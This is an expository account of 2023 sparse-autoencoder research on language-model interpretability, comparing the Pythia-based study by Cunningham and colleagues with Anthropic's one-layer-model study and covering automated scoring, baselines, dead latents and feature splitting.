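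3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Have it predict the activation on each token in five more of the top fragments and in five random fragments where the activation varies.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations across all ten fragments.

The correlation is the automated interpretability score. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship. GPT-3.5 made the predictions because the method needs the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, and OpenAI's public interface supplied these for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4, as Cunningham and colleagues later explained.

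GPT-4 explained one latent, a different one from Riggs's number 52, as "the dollar sign symbol, which represents amounts in financial data", and the explanation scored 0.38. In one of the latent's top passages, which listed prices in three currencies, its activations were 5.5 on the pound sign, 3.7 on the euro sign, 4.9 on the dollar sign and 0 on the other 11 tokens. If GPT-3.5 had followed the explanation literally and predicted 10 for the dollar sign and 0 for everything else, the correlation between predicted and actual activations on this passage would have been 0.55. If the explanation had said "currency symbols" and GPT-3.5 had predicted 10 for all three, the correlation would have been 0.98. A low score can therefore mean that the latent has no clear meaning or that GPT-4 badly described a latent with a clear meaning.

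High scores were rare in the original work too, where OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons (about one in 300) scored at least 0.8. A high score also doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited OpenAI's explanations, partly by changing a neuron's value to see whether the model's behavior changed as the explanation implied, and called the findings "inauspicious". The volunteers could still use the score to compare methods, as long as its errors did not favor one of them.

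### The MLP comparison

Cunningham compared the latents with four other sets of directions in Pythia-70M: the neurons, random directions, and the directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, and ICA finds directions whose readings are as statistically independent of one another as possible.

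On an MLP layer, the latents scored higher than all four. The SAE had 2,048 latents, the same as the number of neurons, so the advantage did not come from having more directions. It was the only MLP dictionary the group had scored, and because of the cost, Cunningham scored only the first 40 to 150 directions in each set. The order is arbitrary for neurons and latents, but PCA lists its most important directions first, and about the first 30 were highly interpretable. The sample therefore favored PCA, which still did no better than the neurons.

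A more serious concern was that the latents had a built-in advantage over the neurons and random directions. A latent's learned bias is almost always negative, so the latent stays at zero until the activation along its direction passes a threshold. This removes much of the interference from other features. The neurons and random directions had no such threshold, and perhaps any direction would look cleaner with one.

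To test this, Cunningham removed the bias from the latents, and they still scored clearly higher than neurons or random directions. He then gave random directions a proportionate negative bias and a ReLU, and their scores did not noticeably improve. These results suggest that the SAE scored higher because it had found better directions, not because of the threshold.

The evidence was weaker when he scored only the random fragments. The latents without their bias were then almost useless for predicting activations, while neurons and random directions perhaps gained slightly from having a bias. His claim that the latents' directions were better even without the bias thus relied on the score that combined top and random fragments, which he soon found misleading on the residual stream. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) later made the claim more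 credible. It compared latents with neurons after keeping only the most active neurons on each token, which also removes weak activations, and still found the latents much more interpretable.

### The null result on the residual stream

When Cunningham repeated the comparison on the residual stream, the latents scored no higher than the stream's own coordinates. He found this especially odd because the theory of superposition seemed to fit the residual stream better than the MLP layers. The coordinates also scored higher than both random directions and MLP neurons, which was surprising because researchers had little reason to expect individual coordinates to mean anything.

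He then scored the top fragments and the random fragments separately, and the latents now beat every baseline on both. The separate and combined results can differ because a correlation over both groups together also reflects the difference between the groups. A small invented example shows how large this effect can be.

| Fragment | Actual activations | Predicted activations | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
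| Top | 8, 6, 8, 6 | 8, 8, 6, 6 | 0 |
| Random | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Both together | all eight values | all eight values | 0.9 |

The predictions are worthless within each fragment. The combined score is high only because both the actual and predicted values are higher in the top fragment.

Some residual-stream coordinates stayed high throughout a passage, such as one consisting largely of numbers. Given an explanation like "numeric values, sequences, and lists", GPT-3.5 could tell those passages from random ones but could not predict which tokens within a passage had higher activations. Cunningham concluded that the null result was misleading and that the latents were clearly more interpretable for anyone studying how the model processes a sequence.

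The sampling supports his complaint. The 20 top fragments are 0.04% of the 50,000, but such fragments make up half of the text used for scoring. The combined score therefore gives the difference between top and ordinary fragments far more weight than it has in normal text.

Separate scoring has its own bias. A sparse latent is off for most tokens even in its top fragments, so a good explanation has large jumps to predict. A coordinate that stays high for a whole passage leaves only small fluctuations to predict, and an explanation gets no credit for identifying the passage, even though "this text is mostly numbers" is an understandable thing for a model to represent. Whether the latents compare favorably depends partly on whether one wants to explain tokens or passages. Cunningham had a sensible reason for choosing tokens, but he chose after seeing an unfavorable result from the standard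 score, which he did present first.

He also found that latents with a close match in another dictionary scored better than the rest, even on the combined score. Some of these responded to simple, common words, such as the article "a" or "as" in comparisons. Their high scores may be due more to how easy such words are to describe than to agreement between dictionaries identifying real features.

A larger and more representative sample would avoid the choice between the two scores. In *Beyond Top Activations*, which includes work on image models, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues likewise warn that judging explanations only on the highest-activating inputs is unreliable. They recommend a correlation over the full range of activations, but estimate that having people label 50,000 images for a single explanation would cost about $600. Language models have made scoring far cheaper. EleutherAI later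 estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million latents would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

Random fragments alone were a poor substitute with the 2023 budget, because five of them contain only 320 tokens and a rare latent may hardly fire in so few. Cunningham and colleagues therefore returned to the combined score in their finished paper and reported random fragments as a check. They also found the residual-stream coordinates no more interpretable than random directions, which contradicts the July result. This time they had replaced negative values with zeros for both baselines, which may explain some of the difference.

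## From forum posts to an ICLR 2024 paper

By September 2023 the volunteers had repeated the comparison on all six layers of Pythia-70M and begun to test whether the latents influence the model's predictions. Cunningham and colleagues released the results as a preprint on 15 September, nine months after Conjecture's interim report.

The researchers worked mainly on the residual stream, which has 512 dimensions in this model. The training text came from the Pile, a large public collection. They trained each SAE on 10 to 50 million activations, usually for one to three passes, but used ten passes for the SAEs in the main comparison. Because they tied the weights and left out the decoder bias, each SAE had one matrix, whose rows were the dictionary, and one bias vector.

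As the researchers raised the L1 penalty, accuracy fell smoothly, with no bend in the curve as a sign of a natural setting. Conjecture's checks had depended on finding such a sign. Cunningham and colleagues took its absence as some evidence that activations have no single correct sparse decomposition, but said that confirming this would take many more experiments.

### Scores by layer

For the main comparison they used SAEs with 1,024 latents, twice the number of dimensions in the stream, and scored 150 directions per method in each layer. The baselines were the same as in July: the stream's own coordinates, random directions, PCA and ICA. They also used the same automated score, which measures how well GPT-3.5 can predict a latent's activations from GPT-4's explanation.

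The paper lists the first five latents from layer 1 (the layers are numbered from 0 to 5). The order of latents is arbitrary, so the sample is fair, but it is very small.

| GPT-4's explanation, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
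| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

These scores average 0.31. The highest-scoring latent apparently responds to unrelated things, while the legal latent, whose explanation names a single subject, scores only 0.19. An explanation that lists two subjects can predict activations well, so a higher average score does not by itself show that the latents are less polysemantic than the baselines.

The latents' lead was greatest in the early layers. In layer 4 they did about as well as ICA, and in layer 5, the last, they barely improved on the baselines. SAEs may work less well in late layers, but Cunningham and colleagues also suspected the scoring method. Late latents may be easiest to explain by their effect on the next token, and the researchers gave GPT-4 only the text on which a latent fired, not what the model predicted next. They did find a layer 5 latent with an obvious role, predicting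 closing parentheses. This example shows that late latents can be meaningful, but it doesn't explain why the average score fell.

ICA deserves the most serious attention of the baselines because it came closest with much less data. The researchers had only a slow implementation, so they trained it on about 4 million activations. A reader asked about ICA under the forum post that announced the paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*. One of the authors replied that ICA cannot find more directions than the space has dimensions, so it cannot learn rare features and more data might not help much. He acknowledged that a better-trained ICA might still beat the one in the paper, and said he would like to see somebody try. The tie in layer 4 may therefore understate what ICA can do.

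Cunningham and colleagues also suggested why ICA did well. When many unrelated features overlap slightly with a direction, their combined interference should follow roughly a bell curve. A rare feature that lies along the direction adds occasional large values, which give the curve a long tail. ICA looks for directions whose values depart from a bell curve, so it should tend to find such features. If this is right, latents with longer tails should have higher scores. They did, but the correlation was weak. The paper's text gives correlations of 0.19 for skew (how lopsided the distribution is) and 0.24 for kurtosis (how heavy its tails are), but its table gives 0.20 and 0.15. Even the largest correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores.

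The researchers ran two checks on whether the comparison was fair. The first tested whether the latents scored higher because their negative bias acts as a threshold, an effect Cunningham had already examined on an MLP layer in July. For the residual stream, the researchers limited the number of PCA or ICA directions active on each token to the average number of active latents in an SAE. This closed only a small fraction of the gap. In the second check, they used only random fragments for scoring. All the scores fell, but the latents still scored higher, most clearly in the early layers.

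Cunningham and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary from half the number of dimensions to eight times that number. Even dictionaries smaller than the space scored well, which complicates the link to superposition. A 512-dimensional space can hold 256 latents without superposition, so a high score for an SAE of that size shows only that its directions are easier to explain than the alternatives. The case for superposition has to come from the larger dictionaries. The researchers argued that if scores hold steady as a dictionary grows, the larger one explains more of the activations with equally interpretable latents. On the residual stream, they could make dictionaries at least four times as large as the number of dimensions before some latents dropped out.

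They could not do this on most MLP layers, where many latents never fired on any text. With twice as many latents as neurons, sometimes fewer than half the latents were active enough to score, which left fewer working latents than neurons. Many died even without an L1 penalty, so the penalty cannot be the only cause. The researchers thought that the layer's nonlinearity leaves much of the activation space empty, and that latents pointing into the empty part get stuck. Using separate encoder and decoder weights kept more latents alive. Many surviving latents still scored higher than neurons, but the paper's claim to have found more directions than dimensions applies mainly to the residual stream.

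### Restoring an answer with a few latents

A latent can be easy to describe even if the model doesn't use it. In July, Riggs had tested whether the model used one latent by removing its direction and watching the predictions change. The paper adds a test on indirect object identification, a task Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 in 2022. In this task, the model should complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna".

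The researchers used the residual stream at layer 12 of Pythia-410M, a larger model in the same family. They ran the model on an original sentence and on a corrupted version that changes its prediction. Then they tried to restore the original prediction by repairing as little of the corrupted activation as possible. With x for the original activation, y for the corrupted one and d_j for the direction of latent j, they replaced y with

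z = y + Σ_j (h_j(x) − h_j(y)) d_j,

where the sum covers only a chosen set of latents. If a latent reads 4 on the original sentence and 1 on the corrupted one, the formula adds three times its direction. The rest of the activation stays corrupted. If the model now predicts what it predicted for the original, the chosen latents carry the information at that layer which the task requires.

To find a small set of latents, the researchers removed latents one at a time until the next removal did more damage than a threshold allowed. They measured damage by the KL divergence, which is how far the model's predicted probabilities were from those for the original sentence, with zero meaning an exact match. They varied the threshold to plot how closely the predictions matched for each number of repairs, and made the same plot for PCA, repairing components instead of latents.

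A very small number of latents restored most of the behavior, and PCA needed more components to get as close. SAEs trained with a stronger L1 penalty needed the fewest latents, but they could not restore the behavior as completely. The formula shows why. If the set includes every latent, the sum equals x' − y', where x' and y' are the SAE's copies of x and y, and so

z = x' + (y − y').

Patching every SAE feature gives the SAE's copy of the original activation, plus the part of the corrupted activation that the SAE failed to copy. This equals the original activation only if the SAE makes the same error on both sentences. PCA with all its components makes no error, so it can restore the original exactly. PCA is therefore better if the number of repairs does not matter, though SAEs are better for making a few precise ones.

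Part of the SAE's advantage follows from sparsity alone. Only latents that fire on at least one of the two sentences can contribute to the sum. PCA coefficients are almost never exactly zero, and changing the sentence usually changes nearly all of them. Another sparse code, such as one with random dictionary directions, would have been a tougher baseline. Cunningham and colleagues claim in their abstract to locate the causes of the behavior "to a finer degree than previous decompositions", but a comparison with PCA on one task at one layer is weak evidence for such a general claim.

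### The apostrophe latent

The paper's case studies return to single latents in Pythia-70M. Latent 556 fires mostly on apostrophes, which account for nearly all of its strongest activations, while its weaker ones include other punctuation. When the researchers subtracted the latent's contribution from the residual stream, this mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token. This makes sense for a latent that helps the model complete possessives and words like "let's". The scores of about 12,000 other tokens also fell, mostly by tiny amounts, and the published plot omits changes below 0.1.

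Two other latents respond to apostrophes, one in words like "I'll" and the other in words like "don't". This division follows what the model has to predict next. It is more informative than apostrophe detection alone, which requires only looking at the token.

For contrast, the researchers showed the coordinate of the residual stream that best represented apostrophes. It responded to different things at different strengths, and apostrophes made up only a small part of its middle and lower range. The researchers chose both examples by hand. They searched for latents that fired on an apostrophe in a test sentence, and number 556 was not the strongest. Of the two stronger latents, one mainly read an outlier coordinate (one with unusually large values), and the other fired on apostrophes after O, as in "O'Brien". The comparison therefore shows that the SAE can produce a cleaner unit than any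 single coordinate, but not how often it does.

Their plots of activations by token also work only for latents that fire on a few different tokens, such as full stops, line breaks or the word "the". Because this could suggest that SAEs find little else, the forum post includes latents for whole contexts, such as medical text, biology, German and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

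### Tracing a closing parenthesis

The researchers also used latents to study how one layer's computation depends on earlier layers. They started with the layer 5 latent that predicts closing parentheses. Because layer 5 is the last layer, they could convert the latent's direction directly into scores for output tokens. The highest-scoring tokens were all variants of the closing parenthesis.

To find what activated the target latent, they took its highest activation in their data, M, and sampled 20 passages where it fired at between M/2 and M. They reran the model on these passages, each time removing a different latent from layer 4, and ranked the layer 4 latents by how much their removal lowered the target's activation. They then repeated the procedure on the most important of these, working back through the model. This produced a tree of latents, which they labeled by hand. They interpreted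 the earlier latents as detecting situations where a parenthesis is about to close, such as after a date or an acronym.

The procedure is automatic apart from the labels, and every link in the tree comes from an intervention rather than a correlation. But the researchers sampled only the upper half of the latent's range, so they learned what drives strong activations and nothing about weak ones. They also trained the dictionaries on the residual stream, which sums the outputs of the attention and MLP layers, so the tree cannot show which of these did the computation at each step. Many connected latents pointed in similar directions and had similar meanings. Since each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, some links may just show one feature passing through a layer unchanged.

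The researchers tried a method based on the model's weights, which would have avoided sampling passages. They passed layer 4 directions through the MLP weights and looked for matching latents in layer 5, but found no meaningful connections. They suspected that a single direction is too unlike the inputs the MLP normally receives.

### What the reconstructions lose

All these tests concern the part of an activation that the SAE captures. To measure what it misses, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 2 with the SAE's copies, which raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is in effect the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, and the loss is its logarithm, so the loss rose by 0.47. This is a large increase for changing a single layer, and the authors acknowledged that they had not fully captured the model's internal representations.

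They were blunter on the forum, where they began a section headed "Did We Find All the Features?" with "No." In preliminary results for layer 4 of GPT-2 small, with about 60 latents active per token, an SAE trained directly to preserve the model's predictions raised perplexity by 2.6. They considered this quite small for four months' work by three main researchers. They thought that either better mathematicians or engineers might close the remaining gap, or the model might represent some features in a way that no set of directions can capture. In the second case, the passages with the largest errors would be worth studying as counterexamples to the theory.

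An SAE trained on predictions has already learned something about how the model uses its activations, so tests like removing the apostrophe latent would no longer be independent evidence of what a latent means.

The authors added that even a perfect reconstruction would not prove that every latent has a single meaning. They also worried that each additional thousand latents might only halve the remaining error, in which case no finite dictionary would remove it. Their most ambitious goal is to list all the features a network uses and so gain assurance that it cannot, or will not, do certain dangerous things. The remaining error matters a great deal for that goal, because a dangerous capability could depend on the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

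### Revisions and a reader's objection

Several researchers had commented on drafts before the release, including William Saunders, a member of the OpenAI team that developed the automated score. Cunningham and colleagues then revised the preprint twice, on 19 September and 4 October.

The causal experiments differed between versions of the preprint. One version tests concept erasure, in which researchers try to remove one kind of information from a model while disturbing its other behavior as little as possible. The authors measured the disturbance on the first 10,000 sequences of the Pile and found it significantly smaller when they erased the relevant latents than when they used other methods. One of those methods, based on the difference between the average activations of two groups, did so much damage at the last layer that they left that point off the plot. The causal claim in the October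 abstract is about indirect object identification instead.

Another change began with a reader's comment on the forum post. The reader remarked that the paper seemed to have no related-work section, and that most citations in its introduction were to other safety research teams, such as those at Anthropic, OpenAI, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research. The comment listed seven papers on sparsity from the wider literature. One, *Elite BackProp*, trains image classifiers so that only some neurons are active for each class. Another, *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, lets a model's attention ignore some words completely.

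One of the authors replied that he had searched the literature only for ways of decomposing the activations of existing models, and that he had never had much confidence in training models to be interpretable from the start. But he had seen almost none of the papers, which he said suggested "a big hole in my knowledge", and he promised to add much more background.

The objection did not undermine the results, because most of the listed papers are about building sparsity into a network, while an SAE analyzes an already trained network. The introduction also cited the closest earlier work the authors knew of, a 2021 study by Yun and colleagues that applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a language model. But the objector's surprise fits the separation between research communities that Saphra and Wiegreffe described, and a specialist in sparse networks would have had good reason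 to ask how the new method compared with older ones.

The October version has a related-work section that cites three of the seven papers. The acknowledgments include Scott Emmons, who is probably the reader, since the author addressed the reader as Scott in the reply. So within three weeks of its release, the paper seems to have received some of the feedback that referees usually give through the forum thread.

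Cunningham and colleagues presented the work as a poster at the NeurIPS 2023 workshop Attributing Model Behavior at Scale. The workshop abstract is the same as the October one but without the sentence on indirect object identification. ICLR then accepted the paper for its 2024 conference, again as a poster. The abstract in the ICLR proceedings matches the October preprint's word for word, but Huben is listed first instead of Cunningham, so the paper can appear in reference lists under either name. Logan Riggs is also listed as Logan Smith.

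## Anthropic's parallel study of a one-layer model

On 4 October 2023, the day of the preprint's second revision, Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity* on Anthropic's website. They used the same basic method as Cunningham and colleagues, who had studied existing models with 6 and 24 layers. But they applied it to a one-layer model they had trained themselves, and trained their SAEs on at least 160 times as much data.

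The model has one attention block and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. The team trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, far more than a model this small needs, hoping to make its representations cleaner. With only one layer, the MLP's output goes almost directly into the scores for the next token. Apart from a rescaling step, a latent therefore raises or lowers each token's score in proportion to the latent's activation. This made the effects of latents easy to calculate, but the researchers acknowledged that it might also make their results less likely to hold in deeper models.

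To train the SAEs, the team ran the model on 40 million passages, took activations from 250 tokens in each and shuffled them. Each SAE trained on just over 8 billion activations, without repeats. The SAEs had from 512 to 131,072 latents, or 1 to 256 times the number of neurons, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096. The team also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point to see whether the same latents would appear.

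### The Arabic-script latent

Latent 3450 responds to Arabic script, which Arabic, Farsi and Urdu use. Bricken and colleagues studied it closely, along with latents for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. They said they picked these latents because a simple program can recognize such text.

For Arabic, the program scores a string s by how much more probable it is in Arabic text than in text generally:

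log [P(s | Arabic) / P(s)] = log [P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic)].

The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. If a string consists entirely of Arabic characters, the program takes P(Arabic | s) as 1, and the score is ln(1/0.0013), or about 6.6. Otherwise, the program uses one in ten billion, and the score is about −16. Each token gets the highest score of any stretch of text that ends with it.

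The researchers used these scores to measure specificity, which is how often the text is Arabic when the latent fires. Overall, 81% of the tokens that activate the latent are Arabic, more than 600 times Arabic's share of the training text. The figure is 25% when the latent is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5. The team argued that weak activations matter less because they have less effect on the output. This argument works well for a one-layer model, though they conceded that there might be some polysemanticity at low activations.

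The latent did less well on sensitivity, which is how often it fires when the text is Arabic. In a random sample it missed five cases of the prefix "al-", which means "the", but another Arabic latent fired on all five. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. Latent 3450 usually fires only on the second, and a third latent fires on the first. To measure specificity and sensitivity together, the team calculated the correlation between each latent's activation and its program's score over 40 million tokens. It was 0.74 for Arabic, 0.8 for DNA, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. The team attributed the low base64 figure mainly to the program, which also accepts hexadecimal numbers, although the model has a separate latent for those.

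To find out what the latent does, the researchers first calculated its effect on the score of every token in the vocabulary. Most effects were close to zero, but the latent greatly increased the scores of a small, separate group of tokens, mostly Arabic characters or parts of them. They then set the latent to zero throughout a passage, which made the model worse at predicting the Arabic tokens. Finally, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, a sequence it would normally continue. When they held the latent at its highest observed value, the model wrote Arabic script instead.

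The Arabic latent does not seem to correspond to any single neuron. The researchers looked at the 20 passages that most activated each neuron and found Arabic in only one passage, for one neuron. The latent's direction gives a weight of at least 0.1 to 27 neurons, and the three largest weights are negative. Those neurons could in principle cancel one another to leave a single one, so the team also looked for the neuron whose activations best matched the latent's. That neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic a small part. It is also the best match for the Hebrew latent, with a correlation of only 0.1.

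In the second transformer, the most similar latent had a correlation of 0.91 with the Arabic one. Across all the latents the team analyzed, the median correlation with the best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This is a stronger test than comparing two SAEs trained on one model, as Conjecture had done, because here the models differed too. But both models had the same design and training data, and both SAEs had the same loss, so they could still share a bias. The two Arabic latents were much less similar in their effects on token scores, with a correlation of 0.23. The researchers attributed this to interference, meaning small, accidental effects on tokens that have nothing to do with Arabic.

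### Blinded ratings and automated scores

To assess typical latents rather than a few hand-picked ones, co-author Adam Jermyn rated a random set of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The team divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them to avoid relying on the strongest activations. Jermyn formed one interpretation of each unit, then scored individual intervals against it.

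| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the tokens that activate the unit fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the tokens the unit makes more likely fit it | 0–3 |
| If some of those do not fit, whether their effects are clearly separate in size | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because full marks on the third criterion rule out points on the fourth. Jermyn rated 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means he could not suggest what the typical neuron represented.

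The difference is too large to be explained by the rater's taste, but the procedure had weaknesses. The only rater had helped write the rubric, and he may have been able to guess which units were neurons. On random text, the average latent was inactive on 88% of tokens and the average neuron on only 54%, so the examples could look quite different to someone who knew the model.

For a larger sample, the team used Claude 2, an Anthropic language model, to write explanations and predict activations from them. Claude was given 49 short examples to write each explanation, and then predicted activations for 60 new examples of nine tokens each. Thirty of these came from across the latent's activation range, and ten were random. The other 20 contained the tokens that most activated the latent, but in different contexts. These 20, which had no equivalent in Cunningham and colleagues' test, make the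 test harder because if a latent fires on "the" only in writing about machine learning, the explanation "the word 'the'" will produce wrong predictions.

Latents scored clearly higher than neurons on this test, but the result depended on the mix of examples, as it had for the volunteers in July. When the team weighted the examples to match ordinary text, nearly all the weight went to random passages where the latents almost never fire, and many latents scored close to zero. The neurons' scores changed less. The team considered this weighting misleading because it gives higher scores to explanations that mostly predict zeros and severely lowers scores for a few false alarms.

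In a separate test, Claude used an explanation of a latent or neuron to judge which tokens that latent or neuron would make more likely. Half the tokens were ones it did make more likely, and half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons.

For comparison, the researchers erased what the transformer had learned by shuffling the numbers within each of its weight matrices, then trained an SAE on the result. The latents from this scrambled model had a higher median score for predicted activations than those from the trained model. Many of them fired on a single token, such as "span" or "nature", which made them very easy to explain. Among latents that responded to more than one token, those from the trained model scored higher, while those from the scrambled model did about as well as neurons. Jermyn's ratings also favored the trained model, partly because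 the rubric gives points for sensible effects on the output. Claude did no better than chance on the test of those effects with the scrambled model.

A high automated score therefore does not show that a latent reflects anything the model has learned. A latent's effect on the output is better evidence, since the scrambled model could not reproduce it. Bricken and colleagues reported the higher scores in an appendix. In the main text, they mentioned the single-token latents and said they could not make sense of the others.

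### Reviving dead latents

Cunningham and colleagues had struggled with MLP layers because so many latents died. The Anthropic team gave dead latents a new start during training, which they called resampling:

1. After 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 training steps, find every latent that has not fired in the last 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activations.
2. Measure the SAE's loss on 819,200 activations, and give each one a chance of selection proportional to the square of its loss.
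3. For each dead latent, draw one of these activations, scale it to length 1 and use it as the latent's new dictionary direction.
4. Point the latent's encoder row the same way, but make it only a fifth as long as the average for living latents. Set its bias to zero.
5. Clear the optimizer's records for the weights that have changed.

Because of the squaring, an activation with three times the loss is nine times as likely to be drawn, so new latents start where the dictionary does badly. The short encoder row keeps them from firing strongly and disrupting other latents. The last resampling comes a tenth of the way through training, which leaves revived latents plenty of time to move away from the raw activations they copied. Resampling still made the loss jump suddenly, and training failed altogether if the team resampled too often.

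In the 4,096-latent dictionary, 168 latents never fired on 100 million tokens. Another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million, and the researchers found that latents this rare were usually meaningless. That leaves 3,636, or about seven for each neuron. When Anthropic announced the paper, it said the team had decomposed the layer into "more than 4000 features", which includes the dead ones. Even so, the result is far better than what the volunteers achieved on MLP layers, though resampling may not be the only reason. The team also used a smaller model, separate encoder and decoder weights and much more data, and they did not run controlled experiments to separate the effects of their changes to the SAE.

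The dictionary recovered 79% of the loss, and the largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. The team says, without showing the data, that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer can reach similar percentages, which makes these figures less impressive.

### Feature splitting

With 512 latents, the SAE learned one latent for base64. With 4,096 it learned three, and with 16,384 it learned many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

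Of the three base64 latents, one responds more to letters and another to digits. These two predict almost the same tokens, except that the digit latent gives other digits low scores, because the tokenizer joins neighboring digits into one token and a single digit is therefore rarely followed by another. The researchers could not explain the third latent until they noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", base64 for six spaces. It turned out to detect base64 that encodes readable text. Nobody had thought to look for such a latent, so finding it shows an advantage of a method that needs no labels.

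The team suggested that a model stores related features in tight clusters because they have similar effects on its output. A small dictionary covers each cluster with one broad latent, and a larger one splits the cluster among several. If this is right, a researcher does not need to know the correct number of features, which Conjecture's three checks were designed to find. Dictionaries of different sizes would describe the same features in more or less detail. However, latents sometimes merge as well as split when the dictionary grows.

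Splitting may also be partly an artifact of the SAE. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics and mathematics. The model might represent "the" and "physics" separately, while the L1 penalty pushes the SAE to combine them, since one active latent incurs a smaller penalty than two. The researchers acknowledged this possibility but suspected that the model does combine them to some extent. If it only added the scores for words that follow "the" to the scores for physics words, its predictions would be less sharp than if it had a dedicated feature for "the" in physics. They did not test which explanation was right.

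The team kept finding rarer latents as they enlarged the dictionary, so there were still more to find even in this small model. They calculated that an SAE with 100 times as many latents as neurons would need about 20 billion parameters for a single MLP layer of 10,000 neurons. Like Conjecture, they thought that training the SAE might cost more than training the model itself. They were still optimistic, and in 2024 Anthropic applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models.

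### The two studies side by side

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Mainly the residual stream, with mixed results on MLP layers | MLP layer |
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, with 6 and 24 layers | Two purpose-built models with 1 layer |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Tied, but separate weights kept more latents alive on MLP layers | Separate |
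| Bias | Encoder only | Encoder and decoder |
| Training activations | Up to 50 million, often used more than once | 8 billion, each used once |
| Dictionary size | 0.5 to 8 times the number of dimensions | 1 to 256 times |
| Dead latents | Left alone, with plans to restart them in future | Resampled four times |
| Human assessment | Case studies | Case studies and one blinded rater |
| Automated scoring | GPT-4 explains, GPT-3.5 predicts | Claude 2 does both |
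| Compared with | Neurons or coordinates, random directions, PCA, ICA | Neurons, a model with shuffled weights |
| Tests of effect | Removing latents, restoring an answer, tracing latents across layers | Removing latents, fixing them at high values, calculating effects on token scores |
| Accuracy of the copy | Perplexity rises from 25 to 40 at one layer of Pythia-70M | 79% of loss recovered in the main dictionary |

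The figures in the last row use different scales and come from different models, so they do not show which SAE was more accurate. Nearly all the design choices changed at once, so the comparison also cannot show which one made the most difference.

Both groups found that latents were easier to explain than neurons and had sensible effects on predictions. The differences between the studies make this agreement more persuasive, because the unusual simplicity of a one-layer model could explain Anthropic's results but not those from Pythia. However, both groups relied heavily on automated scores, and only Anthropic tested those scores on a scrambled model.

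### Publishing without referees

The Anthropic team published on its own site, which had room for far more than a conference paper. Readers can browse every latent in 90 dictionaries, see the passages that activate it and the effect of removing it, and view the latents in random order. This answers the charge of cherry-picking better than a longer list of examples would. The article also had room to describe observations such as pairs of latents that activate each other through the text. In variable names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, one latent fires on the capitals and predicts an underscore, while another fires on the underscore and predicts more capitals.

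Bricken and colleagues thank Cunningham, Riggs, Huben and Ewart for detailed comments. They also thank Bruno Olshausen, whose 1997 work with Field underlies the method. A referee might also have insisted on a second rater, a comparison with PCA and ICA, or more prominent reporting of the scrambled model's scores.

The article came with an independent replication by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside the company. He summarized his results in a comment on Anthropic's page and gave the details in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). He trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on another one-layer model with 2,048 neurons. Training used 2 billion tokens and took about 12 hours on one graphics card. He released the SAE and his rough code, and disclosed a bug that had let the lengths of the dictionary directions drift.

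Nanda's SAE recovered 92% of the loss relative to zeroing the layer. Replacing every activation with the average recovered 25%. Measured from that baseline, the SAE recovered (92 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 89%. Six of the first eight latents he examined, excluding the very rare ones, seemed interpretable. This supports the main finding, though the sample is very small and he described his inspection as informal.

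About 60% of Nanda's latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had encoder rows that pointed the same way, though their dictionary directions varied widely. A second SAE with a different random start found the same encoder direction, so Nanda guessed that it reflected something real in the model. A reader replied that these latents might be dying, with the loss pushing them to fire as rarely as possible and all of them converging on the direction that best achieved this.

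In February 2024, Anthropic published a similar explanation. The rare latents put almost all their encoder weight on a few neurons that are weakly active on all text. Because the input from these neurons is nearly constant, the weights act as an extra negative bias that keeps the latent off. The shared direction was a side effect of the L1 penalty turning latents off permanently before they had learned anything useful. Two SAEs learned almost exactly the same direction even though it represented no concept. This is a reason for caution about treating agreement between SAEs as a sign that a latent is real, as researchers often do.

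### The Circuits Updates

That explanation appeared in one of the *Circuits Updates*, collections of short notes that the team began publishing in May 2023 and later described as monthly. They are Anthropic's counterpart to interim forum posts. Some notes report early work that may become a paper, and others make minor points that the team doesn't expect to publish elsewhere. In June 2026, the team was still asking readers to treat the notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

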